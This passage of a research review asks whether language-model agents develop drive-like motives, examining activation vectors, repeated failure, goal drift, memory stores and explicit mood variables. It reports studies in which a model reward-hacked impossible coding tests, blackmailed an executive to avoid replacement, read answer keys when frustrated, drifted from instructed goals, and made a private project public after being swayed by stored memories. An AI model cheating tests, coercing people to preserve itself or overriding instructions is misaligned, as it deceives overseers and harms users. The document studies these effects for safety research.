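Context does carry forward to some extent. In one test, a user says that things with a partner have been either really good or really hard, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The model's later layers still differed between the two versions during the party sentence, and just before the reply the "happy" vector was clearly stronger in the good version. In another test, a passage gives two people different emotions and then refers to each of them again. At the second reference to a person, that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and grew in the later ones, while the other person's stayed low. The model seems to have retrieved each person's emotion when that person was mentioned again.

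Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for an emotional state that stays active even when it isn't relevant to the current text. They generated dialogues in which a preamble gives a character one of 15 emotions, and the character expresses it, hides it, or talks about something else. They trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations while that character spoke. Random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

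| What the character did | Classifier accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussed a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story | 76.0% |
| Discussed other people | 82.6% |

Even on neutral topics, the classifier did nearly six times better than chance. The team was still reluctant to call this a lasting emotional state, because the classifier performed badly outside the generated dialogues. Its signals were very weak on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages that produced the strongest signals had little visible emotional content. The classifier may well have learned quirks of the dialogues. Oddly, it also identified hidden emotions slightly more often than expressed ones, which fits that suspicion.

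Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model may represent it nonlinearly, which this kind of classifier would miss. Or it may be implicit in the keys and values, from which attention can recall it when needed. They don't rule out a continuously active state that their methods failed to find, but they question whether persistence is the right thing to look for in a transformer. An assistant that seems steadily worried across a conversation may be repeatedly activating the same concept from the same earlier text.

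### Pressure from repeated failure

Repeated activation can still look like mounting pressure. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task asked for a function to sum a list of numbers, and one test allowed a ten-thousandth of a second for 100,000 numbers, about a fifth of the time Python's built-in function took.

In the transcript they describe, the "desperate" vector was low while the model read the task and tried the built-in function. It rose after the first failure, spiked during the second attempt, and stayed high through the third. It was active again when the model noticed that the test lists might all contain evenly spaced numbers, whose sum follows from a formula, and decided to write a function that exploits this. The shortcut passes the tests without doing the job the user asked for, a form of cheating called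 reward hacking. The vector dropped once the tests passed, rose partway while the model checked its solution, and dropped again as the model finished.

This is the rise and fall expected of a drive, but it comes from a single transcript. A simpler explanation is that the model writes about failure more as it fails more, so even a vector that responds only to the current sentence would rise. A better test would compare the vector on an identical sentence after one failure and after four.

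The team tested whether the vector influences behaviour by adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model worked. This method is called steering, and a strength of 0.1 means a change one tenth the typical size of the activations. Across seven impossible tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered against "desperate" at 0.1 and about 70 per cent when steered towards it. Steering towards "calm" rather than against it reduced cheating from about 65 per cent to about 10. On the adding task, the model cheated in 30 per cent of runs without steering, in all runs when steered towards "desperate" at 0.05, and in none when steered against it. The text of a run steered towards "desperate" showed no clear sign of desperation, so an operator reading the model's reasoning might not notice.

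The same vector affected a very different choice. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant about to be replaced, and it blackmailed the executive responsible in 22 per cent of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72 per cent. A drive would be expected to affect such different choices, but here the experimenters added the extra desperation.

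Some models express frustration when their answers are repeatedly rejected. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families a task and rejected every answer. In the longest test, the user told the model seven times, in neutral words, that its answer to an unsolvable number puzzle was wrong. Another model scored each of the tested model's replies for expressed frustration from 0 to 10. A second judge's scores were within one point of these for 78 per cent of a sample.

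The average frustration score for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations reached 5 or higher, the range in which it berated itself or announced that it was giving up. Google's Gemini models also showed raised distress. For every other model, less than 1 per cent of conversations reached that range, so frustration that builds up over a conversation is not a general property of transformers.

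The rejections in the context produce the rise in distress, but training determines how steep it is. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo had similar tendencies to express distress before developers trained them as assistants. That training amplified the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma further on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. The share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and the drop extended to questions unrelated to numbers.

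Frustration in Gemma also goes along with other changes in behaviour. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers, without any steering, made it more likely to break rules, and its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own narrated solutions lowered both frustration and rule-breaking, even when the retrained and original models continued identical conversations. Only the weights differed in that comparison, so the text alone doesn't determine the reaction.

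Jhaveri and colleagues call these results preliminary and note that states arising from ordinary conversation are weaker than those researchers produce by steering. In one study they review, conversations could raise a model's activity along a "pain" direction, but the model never chose to harm the user as a result, although it often did under steering. The large steering effects on cheating and blackmail may therefore overstate what an ordinary run of failures would do.

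### Near the end of the context

A long session also uses up the token budget. Late in a coding session at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that it had reached 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient, with part of the user's request still unfinished. Sofroniew and colleagues found that activation of the "desperate" vector rose at this point and activation of the "happy" vector fell. Because this is a single passage, it shows a reaction to the thought of a shrinking budget, not a gradual build-up over the session.

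The same model also shows "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up early. The emotion study did not test whether steering with the "desperate" vector changes how early the model stops, so it is unclear whether that vector contributes. The model could also have learned from training that long transcripts usually end soon.

If pressure near the token limit is a motive, the need behind it is unusual, because the model can't recover used tokens by working well. The pressure ends when the model finishes the task or gets a fresh context.

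### Habits that grow with the transcript

A long context also contains many examples of the model's past actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how this affects goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its instructions. Their agents ran a simulated investment fund, quarter by quarter. The instructions set a goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received emails and news articles containing arguments for a competing goal, such as profit, but no orders to switch.

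The drift score measures how much less an agent invests in line with its goal under pressure than in a run without pressure. An agent that puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. All four models drifted when given a plain statement of the goal. A firmer instruction to ignore the competing goal nearly eliminated the drift.

Agents also drifted when they had to switch goals partway through. They pursued profit for a set period as a step towards cutting emissions, then had to recognise by themselves when to return to the emissions goal. They drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and it left a few of the old ones unsold only in the hardest conditions.

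One possible cause of the drift is that the original goal lies further back in the text as the session goes on. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense sentences, and the drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to continue the pattern of their earlier turns. The team considers this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

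Newer models are harder to push away from their goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with several models from 2025, and with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift. The newer models then took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

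After a longer transcript that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten quarters. The other models typically invested new money correctly but failed to sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

A model's own past can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the opening instructions, replacing the profit goal with a demand for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models mostly switched. The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents only had to rank patients, most models recovered fully when given a transcript of an agent that had drifted from its goal.

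### Holding a level steady

Goal drift concerns a goal with no natural stopping point, whereas a drive aims at a set point. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked whether language models can keep a quantity near a target over a long run. In the simplest version, the agent controls one level and can only add to it:

next level = current level + amount added + random change

The random change is a whole number from −5 to 3 and averages −1, so the level tends to fall slowly, much as an animal's energy does. The agent earns one point for each unit it adds. If the level is more than 10 units from the target in either direction, the agent loses 10 points for every unit of distance. At 11 units above the target, it loses 110 points at every step, far more than it earns by adding a few extra units.

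Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps each, and showed them the current level, the separate rewards and the full history. Some runs went well to the end. In many others, the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then either kept adding units far beyond the target, sometimes in ever larger amounts, or fell into a repetitive cycle. When it had two levels to manage, it might pursue one and neglect the other. The model could not subtract units, so a level 50 above the target would take about 40 steps to drift back into the safe band even if the model stopped adding at once.

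The context window was far from full when these failures began, so lack of space doesn't explain them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models copied their own earlier actions instead of responding to the consequences, which would be consistent with the goal-drift experiments. Their evidence comes partly from reading logs by hand, and both models date from 2024, so we can't infer much from it about how often a current agent would fail this way. The behavior they observed is nearly the opposite of hunger, in which food loses its value as the animal fills up.

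### Comparison with a drive

Measured against the four marks of a drive, the effects of failure and the effects of precedent come out very differently.

| Effect | Builds up | Outlasts its trigger | Affects many choices | Subsides when satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" vector | Yes, in one transcript | While the failures remain in the context | Yes, under steering | Yes, in one transcript |
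| Frustration in Gemma | Yes, over eight turns | While the rejections remain in the context | Some evidence, from rule-breaking | Unclear, since unsolvable puzzles allow no success |
| Pressure near the context limit | Unclear | Until the context ends | Possibly, if it causes early wrap-up | Only if the task ends or the context clears |
| Goal drift | Yes, with more examples | Yes | Mostly within one task | No |
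| Runaway adding in *BioBlue* | Yes, in some runs | Yes | Can crowd out a second objective | No |

The "desperate" vector comes closest to drive-like motivation. Goal drift and runaway adding are better described as habits, because although they grow as the session gets longer, an unmet need does not cause that growth and meeting a need does not stop it.

The hardest mark to judge is whether these effects outlast their triggers. When experimenters remove an intruder from a mouse's cage, the only trace of the fight is in the mouse. When a test fails, the error message stays in the context, and the model can attend to it at every later token. The effect could be said to outlast its trigger, because the failure keeps affecting behaviour after the event, or the trigger could be said to be still present. The choice between these descriptions doesn't change predictions of what the agent will do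 next.

An operator can change an agent's state by editing its transcript. If the operator deletes four error messages and the software recomputes the keys and values, the model will continue exactly as if it had read the edited text from the start. An operator can also copy a state from one agent to another. When Qwen3-235B took over from GPT-4o mini, it received only text, and the drift carried over. Hunger can't be transferred between animals through a record of missed meals.

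A reset removes the failures, the rejections and the model's own past actions, along with the keys and values computed from them, so desperation, frustration and habit return to their starting levels. Pihlakas and Kuriakose carried nothing over between runs, and in many runs the models again behaved sensibly for tens of steps before they failed. If the researchers had kept one transcript going for a thousand steps, the early mistakes would have remained in it as examples for the model to copy.

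A reset doesn't change the weights or the outside world. Gemma keeps its tendency to become frustrated, so another seven rejections would probably make it about as frustrated as before. A fund that bought the wrong shares still owns them, and a program with a shortcut in it still gives wrong answers. If the harness passes a summary to the new session, the summary may bring back part of what the reset removed.

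Resets also limit what safety tests can reveal. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that testing a fresh copy of a model examines only one of the states it might be in after release. They recommend first giving the model a history of successes and failures.

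## Can notes and memory stores carry a motive into the next session?

Suppose the shop agent has to log in to the payment provider's website before it can repair the checkout page, and only the owner can grant it access. The agent tries on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the site refuses it each time. Thursday's session will start with no memory of these attempts, so on Wednesday evening the agent writes in its notes, "still blocked on access, third time", and on Thursday morning the new session reads this. That session might treat the note only as information, or it might pursue access harder than the agent did on Monday because of it.

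Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory systems for agents, describe an agent's choice of action with a formula that helps to locate the note:

a ~ π(a | I, o, m), with m = Retrieve(M, o)

The agent draws its action a from the probabilities π. Its input is the standing instructions I, the current observation o, and m, the memories that the software now fetches from the whole store M. The note can therefore affect what the agent does on Thursday only if it enters M, stays there, and is fetched into m.

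### What the agent writes down

An agent has to decide what to save in its notes before it knows what a later session will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), the company's account of how its Claude models remember, starts from this difficulty. Anthropic tested how well its models handle it with Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player explores a world and wins badges by beating gym leaders. Each model had a folder where it could write whatever it liked and read it back later. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the research, gives the results for an older and a newer model after about 10,000 steps of play.

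| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413, in 225 folders | 10 |
| Characters of notes | Nearly 1,000,000 | About 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object and character. The game kept changing, so these notes soon went out of date, and at one point the model spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost. It left out facts it could read off the screen, such as its money and position. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that this is one game per model, not a statistical comparison. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model overall, so its notes can't be the only reason it won more badges.

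By Fable 5's standard, the shop agent's note is worth saving, because the payment site shows the same refusal every time and the count exists nowhere else. The count grows only if each session reads the previous note and writes a new one. Wednesday's agent can write "third time" only because it has read Tuesday's note about a second refusal. If Thursday's session never sees Wednesday's note, it will probably write "blocked on access" as if for the first time.

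The wording of a note also matters. The model could record an observation, such as "three attempts refused", or a guess, such as "the owner doesn't care about the checkout", and a later session can't easily tell which kind it is reading. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only unverified guesses in one of Anthropic's tests, while the later Opus 5 saved rules it had checked. 杨 also reports that instructing a model to record only its failures made its memory less useful. A store containing only failures would also be the most likely to make each session start out more frustrated than the last.

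### What happens to a note that nobody reads

The saved line will still read "third time" on Thursday and in a month, unless a session or some other program rewrites it.

Some designs make old notes weaker. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a set of safeguards for memory stores that includes a rule for fading, which they take from earlier work:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

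Here w is the note's weight, t is the time since the agent last retrieved it successfully, η sets how fast notes fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The system discards or archives a note whose weight falls below a threshold. With κ set to 1 and η to 10 sessions, we can compare the note's weight with the motive in the earlier worked example, which rises towards 10 while the need goes unmet.

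| Sessions without access and without reading the note | Weight of the note | Motive that builds up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 8.8 |

The scales differ, but what matters is that one column falls while the other rises. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would drop the note at the thirteenth session, when the checkout had been broken longest. Reading the note resets t to zero and restores its full weight of 1, so an agent that reads it every morning keeps it from fading but doesn't strengthen it. Lam and colleagues have a good reason for the rule, since an old note is more likely to be out of date. But the rule works against a need that becomes more pressing with age, and a developer who wanted both the rule and such a need would have to exempt notes about unfinished tasks from fading.

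### Dreaming and other rewriting

Software can also rewrite the store between sessions, a step called consolidation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced the company's version, "dreaming", in May as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores for patterns. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the model reads an existing store and, if the developer wishes, up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new, reorganised store without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the original intact. Developers choose how often to run it and whether to review the changes before they take effect, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents*. Dreaming changes files and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

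Knowledge can build up this way. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude built a wiki from about 350,000 company documents. IT之家's report *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* gives the score on 25 test questions as 13 per cent after 2 dreaming sessions and 48 per cent after 128.

Dreaming can also correct mistakes, as a second Pokémon experiment shows. The player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east to reach Cerulean City. Outside the western entrance are a healing station and a ledge that drops the player back onto the road, with no easy way up again. Claude had wrongly noted that the station was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building it believed it had already crossed the mountain. Qubit reports that in the run with this note, the agent fell from the ledge three times without correcting the note, walked back to the previous town and never reached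 Cerulean City. The researchers then ran dreaming on the same notes. The model compared them with the word-for-word log of the session, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected notes, the agent went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. The correction changed what the agent believed about the map, but its goal of reaching the city stayed the same.

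Consolidation could preserve or erase the history of an unmet need. A careful pass might merge the week's entries into "no access since Monday, three attempts refused", which keeps the count and adds a starting date. A less careful one might treat two of three similar entries as duplicates and keep only "blocked on access". The repetition was the only sign that the problem was mounting, and a program that tidies files is likely to delete it.

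Rewriting notes could also strengthen a motive without any new event. Lam and colleagues illustrate this with a user who says, "I like mild spicy food." A summary turns this into a liking for spicy food, a later summary into a love of very spicy food, and finally the agent recommends wings made with one of the world's hottest peppers. The example is invented, so it doesn't show how often summaries exaggerate preferences or whether they tone them down just as often. The shop agent's note could similarly change from "third time blocked" to "repeatedly blocked" to "the owner never grants access", with no further attempt to log in.

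Lam and colleagues measure such drift by converting the stored text and the true record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracting their similarity from 1. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, T rewritings can produce an error of up to T × ε. If the system checks the notes against a permanent log every N rewritings, the error can't grow beyond roughly N × ε. With ε at 0.01, a hundred rewritings could produce an error of 1, but checking every ten would limit it to about 0.1. This bound assumes that each check brings the error back down to a small fixed amount, and the difficult question is whether real checks do so. Lam and colleagues offer the bound as a hypothesis for others to test. Their measure also records how far a note has moved but not in which direction, so a preference that had intensified would get the same score as one that had faded by the same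 amount.

Even if a note grew stronger with each rewriting, it would not be growing the way a drive does. Hunger rises because the animal hasn't eaten. A note that gained 10% in strength each night it was rewritten would be about 2.6 times as strong after ten nights, whether the agent had been locked out all that time or had never needed the login.

### Whether the next session sees the note

A memory store may hold the right note and still have no effect if the agent doesn't load it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that had saved a rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark. It loaded only six memory entries per task, chosen before it saw the task. The right rule was available on 154 occasions when a puzzle came back, but the agent had it in context on only 40 of them (26 per cent). If the shop agent loaded its access note that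 rarely, and independently each day, the chance of reading it three days running would be under 2 per cent. The count would keep starting over unless a later session found several old notes together and added them up.

Retrieval also limits how many choices a note can affect. Most systems search the memory store for entries that resemble the current task. A search about the checkout will probably find the note, but one about a late parcel probably won't, so the agent will answer the parcel email as it would have on Monday. Hunger made mice more likely to attack pups, which have nothing to do with food. A note that turns up only when the agent is working on the checkout can't affect unrelated behavior in that way.

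Software can get round this by placing some memories at the top of every new session. Anthropic's design loads one layer of memory this way, and one task of dreaming is to move valuable notes into it. 杨 reports that too much preloaded text makes the model worse at following its instructions, so space in this layer is limited. A note about blocked access would have to displace something else, and whoever writes the rules for promoting notes decides which needs the agent is reminded of in every task.

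### Can the model simply ignore it?

Even if Thursday's session loads the line, there is a fair case that the line isn't a motive. It describes a past state in words, so the model can treat it as a report that may be out of date, which a mouse can't do with its hunger. Like a person reading a colleague's handover note, the model can check whether the line is still true, decide that the customer emails matter more, or conclude from the three refusals that the owner wants to handle the login herself.

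A transformer has no separate step in which it judges a note before the note can affect its work. A note may still influence a model that has reasoned its way to setting it aside. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how large that influence can be, even when the text has nothing to do with the task.

They gave agents professional jobs in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each job required the agent to choose the settings for a software tool. In one example, it has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. In the three versions of each job, the agent had no memories of the user, five or six neutral memories of everyday life, or the same number of similar memories that revealed a personal trait, such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk. In the catalogue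 example, the user likes to skim novels, which is no reason to check a catalogue less thoroughly. Each memory made its personal setting clear, so the model had enough information to tell that it was irrelevant to the job.

The score is the share of a job's critical settings that are worse with memories than without them. If two of four critical settings get worse, the score is 0.5. The team averaged the score over 105 jobs, with five trials of each, for eight models from six developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

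| | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral memories | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Memories that reveal a trait | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Excess due to the trait | 0.33 | 0.78 |

These figures describe a worst case, because one model wrote the jobs and memories, tried them on GPT-5.2, and revised them over four attempts to make the drift as large as possible. People then checked that the results were realistic and the memories irrelevant. The scores therefore don't measure how often an agent with an ordinary memory store sets a tool wrongly. The memories could also share words with the tool's settings, such as "quick". To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues gave each job the memories written for a different job with the same trait. The excess fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Matching words may therefore have caused more than half of the effect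 in GPT-5.4, though what remained was still well above the neutral level.

Dabas and colleagues found the effect in real software too. They scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 with settings that looked vulnerable. They could induce drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested and in 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made public a private code project covered by American health-privacy law. People rarely inspect individual settings before an agent's tool runs, so a shift like this can easily go unnoticed.

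Dabas and colleagues also examined the activations and attention of one of the eight models, Llama 3.3 70B, when it was about to fill in a critical setting. The trait memories shifted its activations in the same direction as a direct instruction to behave that way, and drew its attention away from the parts of the text that mattered for the task. Ordinary saved text therefore produced the same general kind of shift that Sofroniew's team had to create by hand, adding the "desperate" vector to Claude's activations, to get large changes in behaviour.

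So "the model can ignore the note" is too confident. But the experiment doesn't show that notes carry drives. Its memories described a user's lasting character, whereas the shop agent's note records the agent's own unfinished tasks. The memories contained no need that could grow or be satisfied. Even when only a small proportion of them revealed the trait, they could produce nearly the full effect. If notes about unmet needs worked the same way, the first would produce most of the effect and the third would add little. An agent would then respond more to the presence of a problem than to how long it had lasted.

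Three widely used memory systems, which automatically select what to store and fetch, did not prevent the drift. When saving a memory, they often dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general rule. The same loss of context could make an access note apply more broadly than its writer intended, by turning "the payment site refused me three times" into "logins on this job are unreliable". Neither prompt warnings nor relevance filters fully solved the problem.

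### When the need is met but the note remains

Suppose an agent has noted that it can't repair a checkout page until the owner grants access. When the owner grants access on Friday, a drive would subside, but the note stays in the memory store. A session has to write a new entry, and later sessions have to follow that entry instead of the old ones. If Friday's session repairs the checkout but ends before updating its notes, Monday's session will read that the work is still blocked.

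An agent may act on outdated information even when its notes are up to date. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, use "state drift" for cases in which the current fact is in the agent's context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version. To separate this from retrieval failures, they asked 306 questions about long conversations and put all the evidence in the prompt. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 36 wrong. Two AI judges from different developers both classed 16 of the 36 (44 per cent) as state drift, the largest category of error. That is about 5 per cent of all the questions, for one model, and it is an upper limit because human annotators found less drift than the judges did. Drift was most common where the answer depended on several sessions, at 10 of 14 failures, compared with 2 of 8 where a single fact had been updated.

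The judges couldn't agree on why the outdated version won, so Fan and colleagues built a test in which the cause is known in advance. In some of its conversations, a value changes but the earlier commitment was stated more forcefully. In others, an incorrect value comes up more often than the correct one. The shop agent's memory store would have both problems on Friday evening, with three lines about being blocked, one of them emphatic, and only one line about access.

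*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Searching the memory doesn't solve this because, as Luo and colleagues observe, an outdated note can match a query as well as a current one. A strict filter might make it worse. Lam and colleagues propose rejecting any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts, and they acknowledge that this could shut out real changes, such as a user's new address. If "no access to the payment site" had become a core fact, the filter would reject a note that the agent now had access.

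Fan and colleagues address this by storing facts with links between them. When a new fact replaces an old one, the system hides the old one and flags everything that depended on it for review. For example, when "access granted" is added, the system would hide "blocked on access" and flag "put off the checkout repair". On their test, 36.3% of answers reflected the current state, compared with 20.5% for the best other method using the same model. Most answers were still wrong, but the test is hard by design and the model was not among the strongest, so a leading model might well do better. Even so, it is probably easier to create a motive in stored notes than to remove it.

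### Wiping, editing and moving the store

An experimenter can find out whether a motive is in the memory store by changing only the store. The model, its instructions, the harness and the shop's website should start out the same in every run. The experimenter also needs many runs with each version of the store and a measure of the motive, such as how often Thursday's agent tries to get the login before doing an equally urgent job.

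| Change to the store | If the store holds the motive | If something else holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | Pursuit of access drops to Monday's level | Pursuit stays the same |
| Change "third time" to "first time" | Pursuit weakens | Pursuit stays the same |
| Give the store to a fresh copy of the model | The copy pursues access as hard as the original | The copy behaves as the original did on Monday |

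Deleting the store, the same step that separates an accumulated motive from a fixed goal, is the crudest of the three. Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks to see whether the agent is learning, and Anthropic has run such a comparison. On a set of database questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, according to IT之家. But a wipe removes knowledge along with any motive, so an agent may stop trying to log in only because it no longer has the address of the login page.

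Editing the notes is a more precise test. The Mt. Moon experiment in effect tested a belief this way, since correcting the folder changed where the agent went. To test for a motive, the edit should keep every useful fact and change only the history of failure. The test also needs a control, like the neutral memories in the tool experiment, in case any change to the notes alters behaviour. Dreaming keeps the original store, so a developer can easily start one session from the old notes and one from the new to see whether consolidation has made the agent more or less insistent.

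After a reset, an AI system is a fresh copy of its model plus a store, so moving the store to another fresh copy of the same model should produce the same behavior. If it doesn't, something outside the store is carrying the motive, perhaps a counter in the harness or a locked account that the original has left behind. Moving the store to a different model is a different test, because the model reading the notes changes too. In the goal-drift experiments, some models recovered after taking over a transcript in which the goal had drifted, and others did not. Where several agents read one shared store, this kind of transfer happens all the time without an experimenter.

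A to-do list would pass all three tests, so a motive that moves with the store is not necessarily drive-like. To check for build-up, the experimenter can prepare otherwise identical stores that record one, three and ten failed attempts, and see whether the agent pursues the login more as the failures increase. If the motive is drive-like, pursuit should fall again when a line is added saying that access has been granted. To check for breadth, the experimenter can give the agent unrelated work, such as refunds, and see whether it cuts more corners there after ten failures than after one. If the agent pursues the login equally after one failure and after ten, the store holds only a reminder. If pursuit rises with the number of failures but stays high after access is granted, the motive is closer to the state-drift failures than to hunger, which subsides after eating.

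## What happens when an agent is given an explicit need variable?

A need variable is a number that the harness raises while a need goes unmet, lowers when the agent meets the need, and shows to the model. It avoids the main faults of a saved note, which doesn't grow more pressing with time and can outlive the problem it describes. Several researchers have built or proposed agents that use a need variable or something close to it.

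### A mood kept outside the model

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) adds a mood to Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with 7 billion weights. The mood consists of three numbers, for valence (pleasant or unpleasant), arousal (calm or excited) and dominance (submissive or in control), which all start at zero. At each turn, a program scores what the user and the model have just written by looking up the words in a list of positive and negative terms. The harness updates the mood from this score and writes the three values into the model's prompt, without changing the model's weights.

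The main update rule has two lines:

next change = μ × last change + (1 − μ) × (score − mood)

next mood = mood + next change

The number μ sets the mood's inertia, or how strongly it tends to keep moving in the same direction. Subaharan tested moderate inertia (μ = 0.8), high inertia (μ = 0.95) and a "first-order" rule with no inertia (μ = 0). In a stateless control, the software scored each turn separately and kept no mood.

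Every run used the same 25-turn philosophical conversation, which turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The five runs in each condition differed only in the model's random choices. A run counted as recovered if valence rose above zero after its lowest point. Subaharan also measured hysteresis, the area between valence's path down and its path back up, to gauge how much the mood depended on its own history.

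| Condition | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| First-order (μ = 0) | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Moderate inertia (μ = 0.8) | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| High inertia (μ = 0.95) | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

With μ at 0, the next mood in Subaharan's equations is mood + (score − mood). The old mood cancels out and leaves the score, so the first-order agent keeps only the last turn's estimate. The equations therefore support less than Subaharan's conclusion that a persistent mood makes recovery possible, and that inertia makes the mood depend more on its past until, at the highest setting, it gets stuck.

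The first-order agent therefore remembers no further back than the stateless one. As Subaharan describes the two conditions, the remaining difference is that the first-order agent's mood goes back into the prompt. A gloomy prompt could produce gloomier replies, which would lower the next score and make the next prompt gloomier. That loop might explain the fall and recovery, but a lasting mood can't. Separating the effect of the loop from that of a lasting mood would take another condition, in which the software keeps a mood but never shows it to the model.

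The zeros in the stateless row are weak evidence. Subaharan says that hysteresis there is zero "by construction", so it isn't a finding. Valence in that condition also stayed near zero throughout, so there was nothing to recover from. A positive value also doesn't prove that a mood has memory. If valence simply copied each turn's score and ran 0, −0.5, −1, 0, 1, the path down would be 0, −0.5, −1 and the path up would be −1, 0, 1, and the differences between them would add up to 1.5.

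The two conditions with inertia do carry something forward. We can estimate how much by assuming that every hostile turn scores −1 and every turn from 14 onwards scores +1, and by ignoring the mood's effect on the model's replies.

| Mood going into turn | μ = 0 | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.18 | −0.44 |
| 14 | −1.00 | −1.35 | −1.19 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −1.20 |
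| 21 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 0.35 |

With inertia, the mood falls over several turns and stays low after the hostility ends. In this idealised case, even the high-inertia mood is positive by turn 21, whereas in Subaharan's runs it had not recovered by turn 25. In those runs, the conciliatory turns may have scored more weakly than the hostile ones, or the model's own gloomy replies may have kept the score low.

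Subaharan also argues that ordinary first-order smoothing, which would keep, say, nine tenths of the old mood at each turn, cannot reproduce the effects of inertia. But the experiment didn't include smoothing, so it doesn't show whether the more complicated rule is necessary.

Even with inertia, the mood follows the tone of the conversation rather than a need, so it is not a drive. If the hostility never ended, the mood would swing around the hostile score and settle there, whereas hunger keeps rising until the animal eats. Subaharan checked beforehand that different fixed moods changed the model's tone and assertiveness, but did not measure any decisions. All twenty runs used the same conversation, so the consistency of the five runs in each condition doesn't show how the mood would behave in another conversation or a later session.

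### A clock that the controllers cannot read

The model receives the mood as an input, but no shortage produces it. In Shkolnikov's simulated dish, by contrast, a clock runs down without ever being an input to the controllers.

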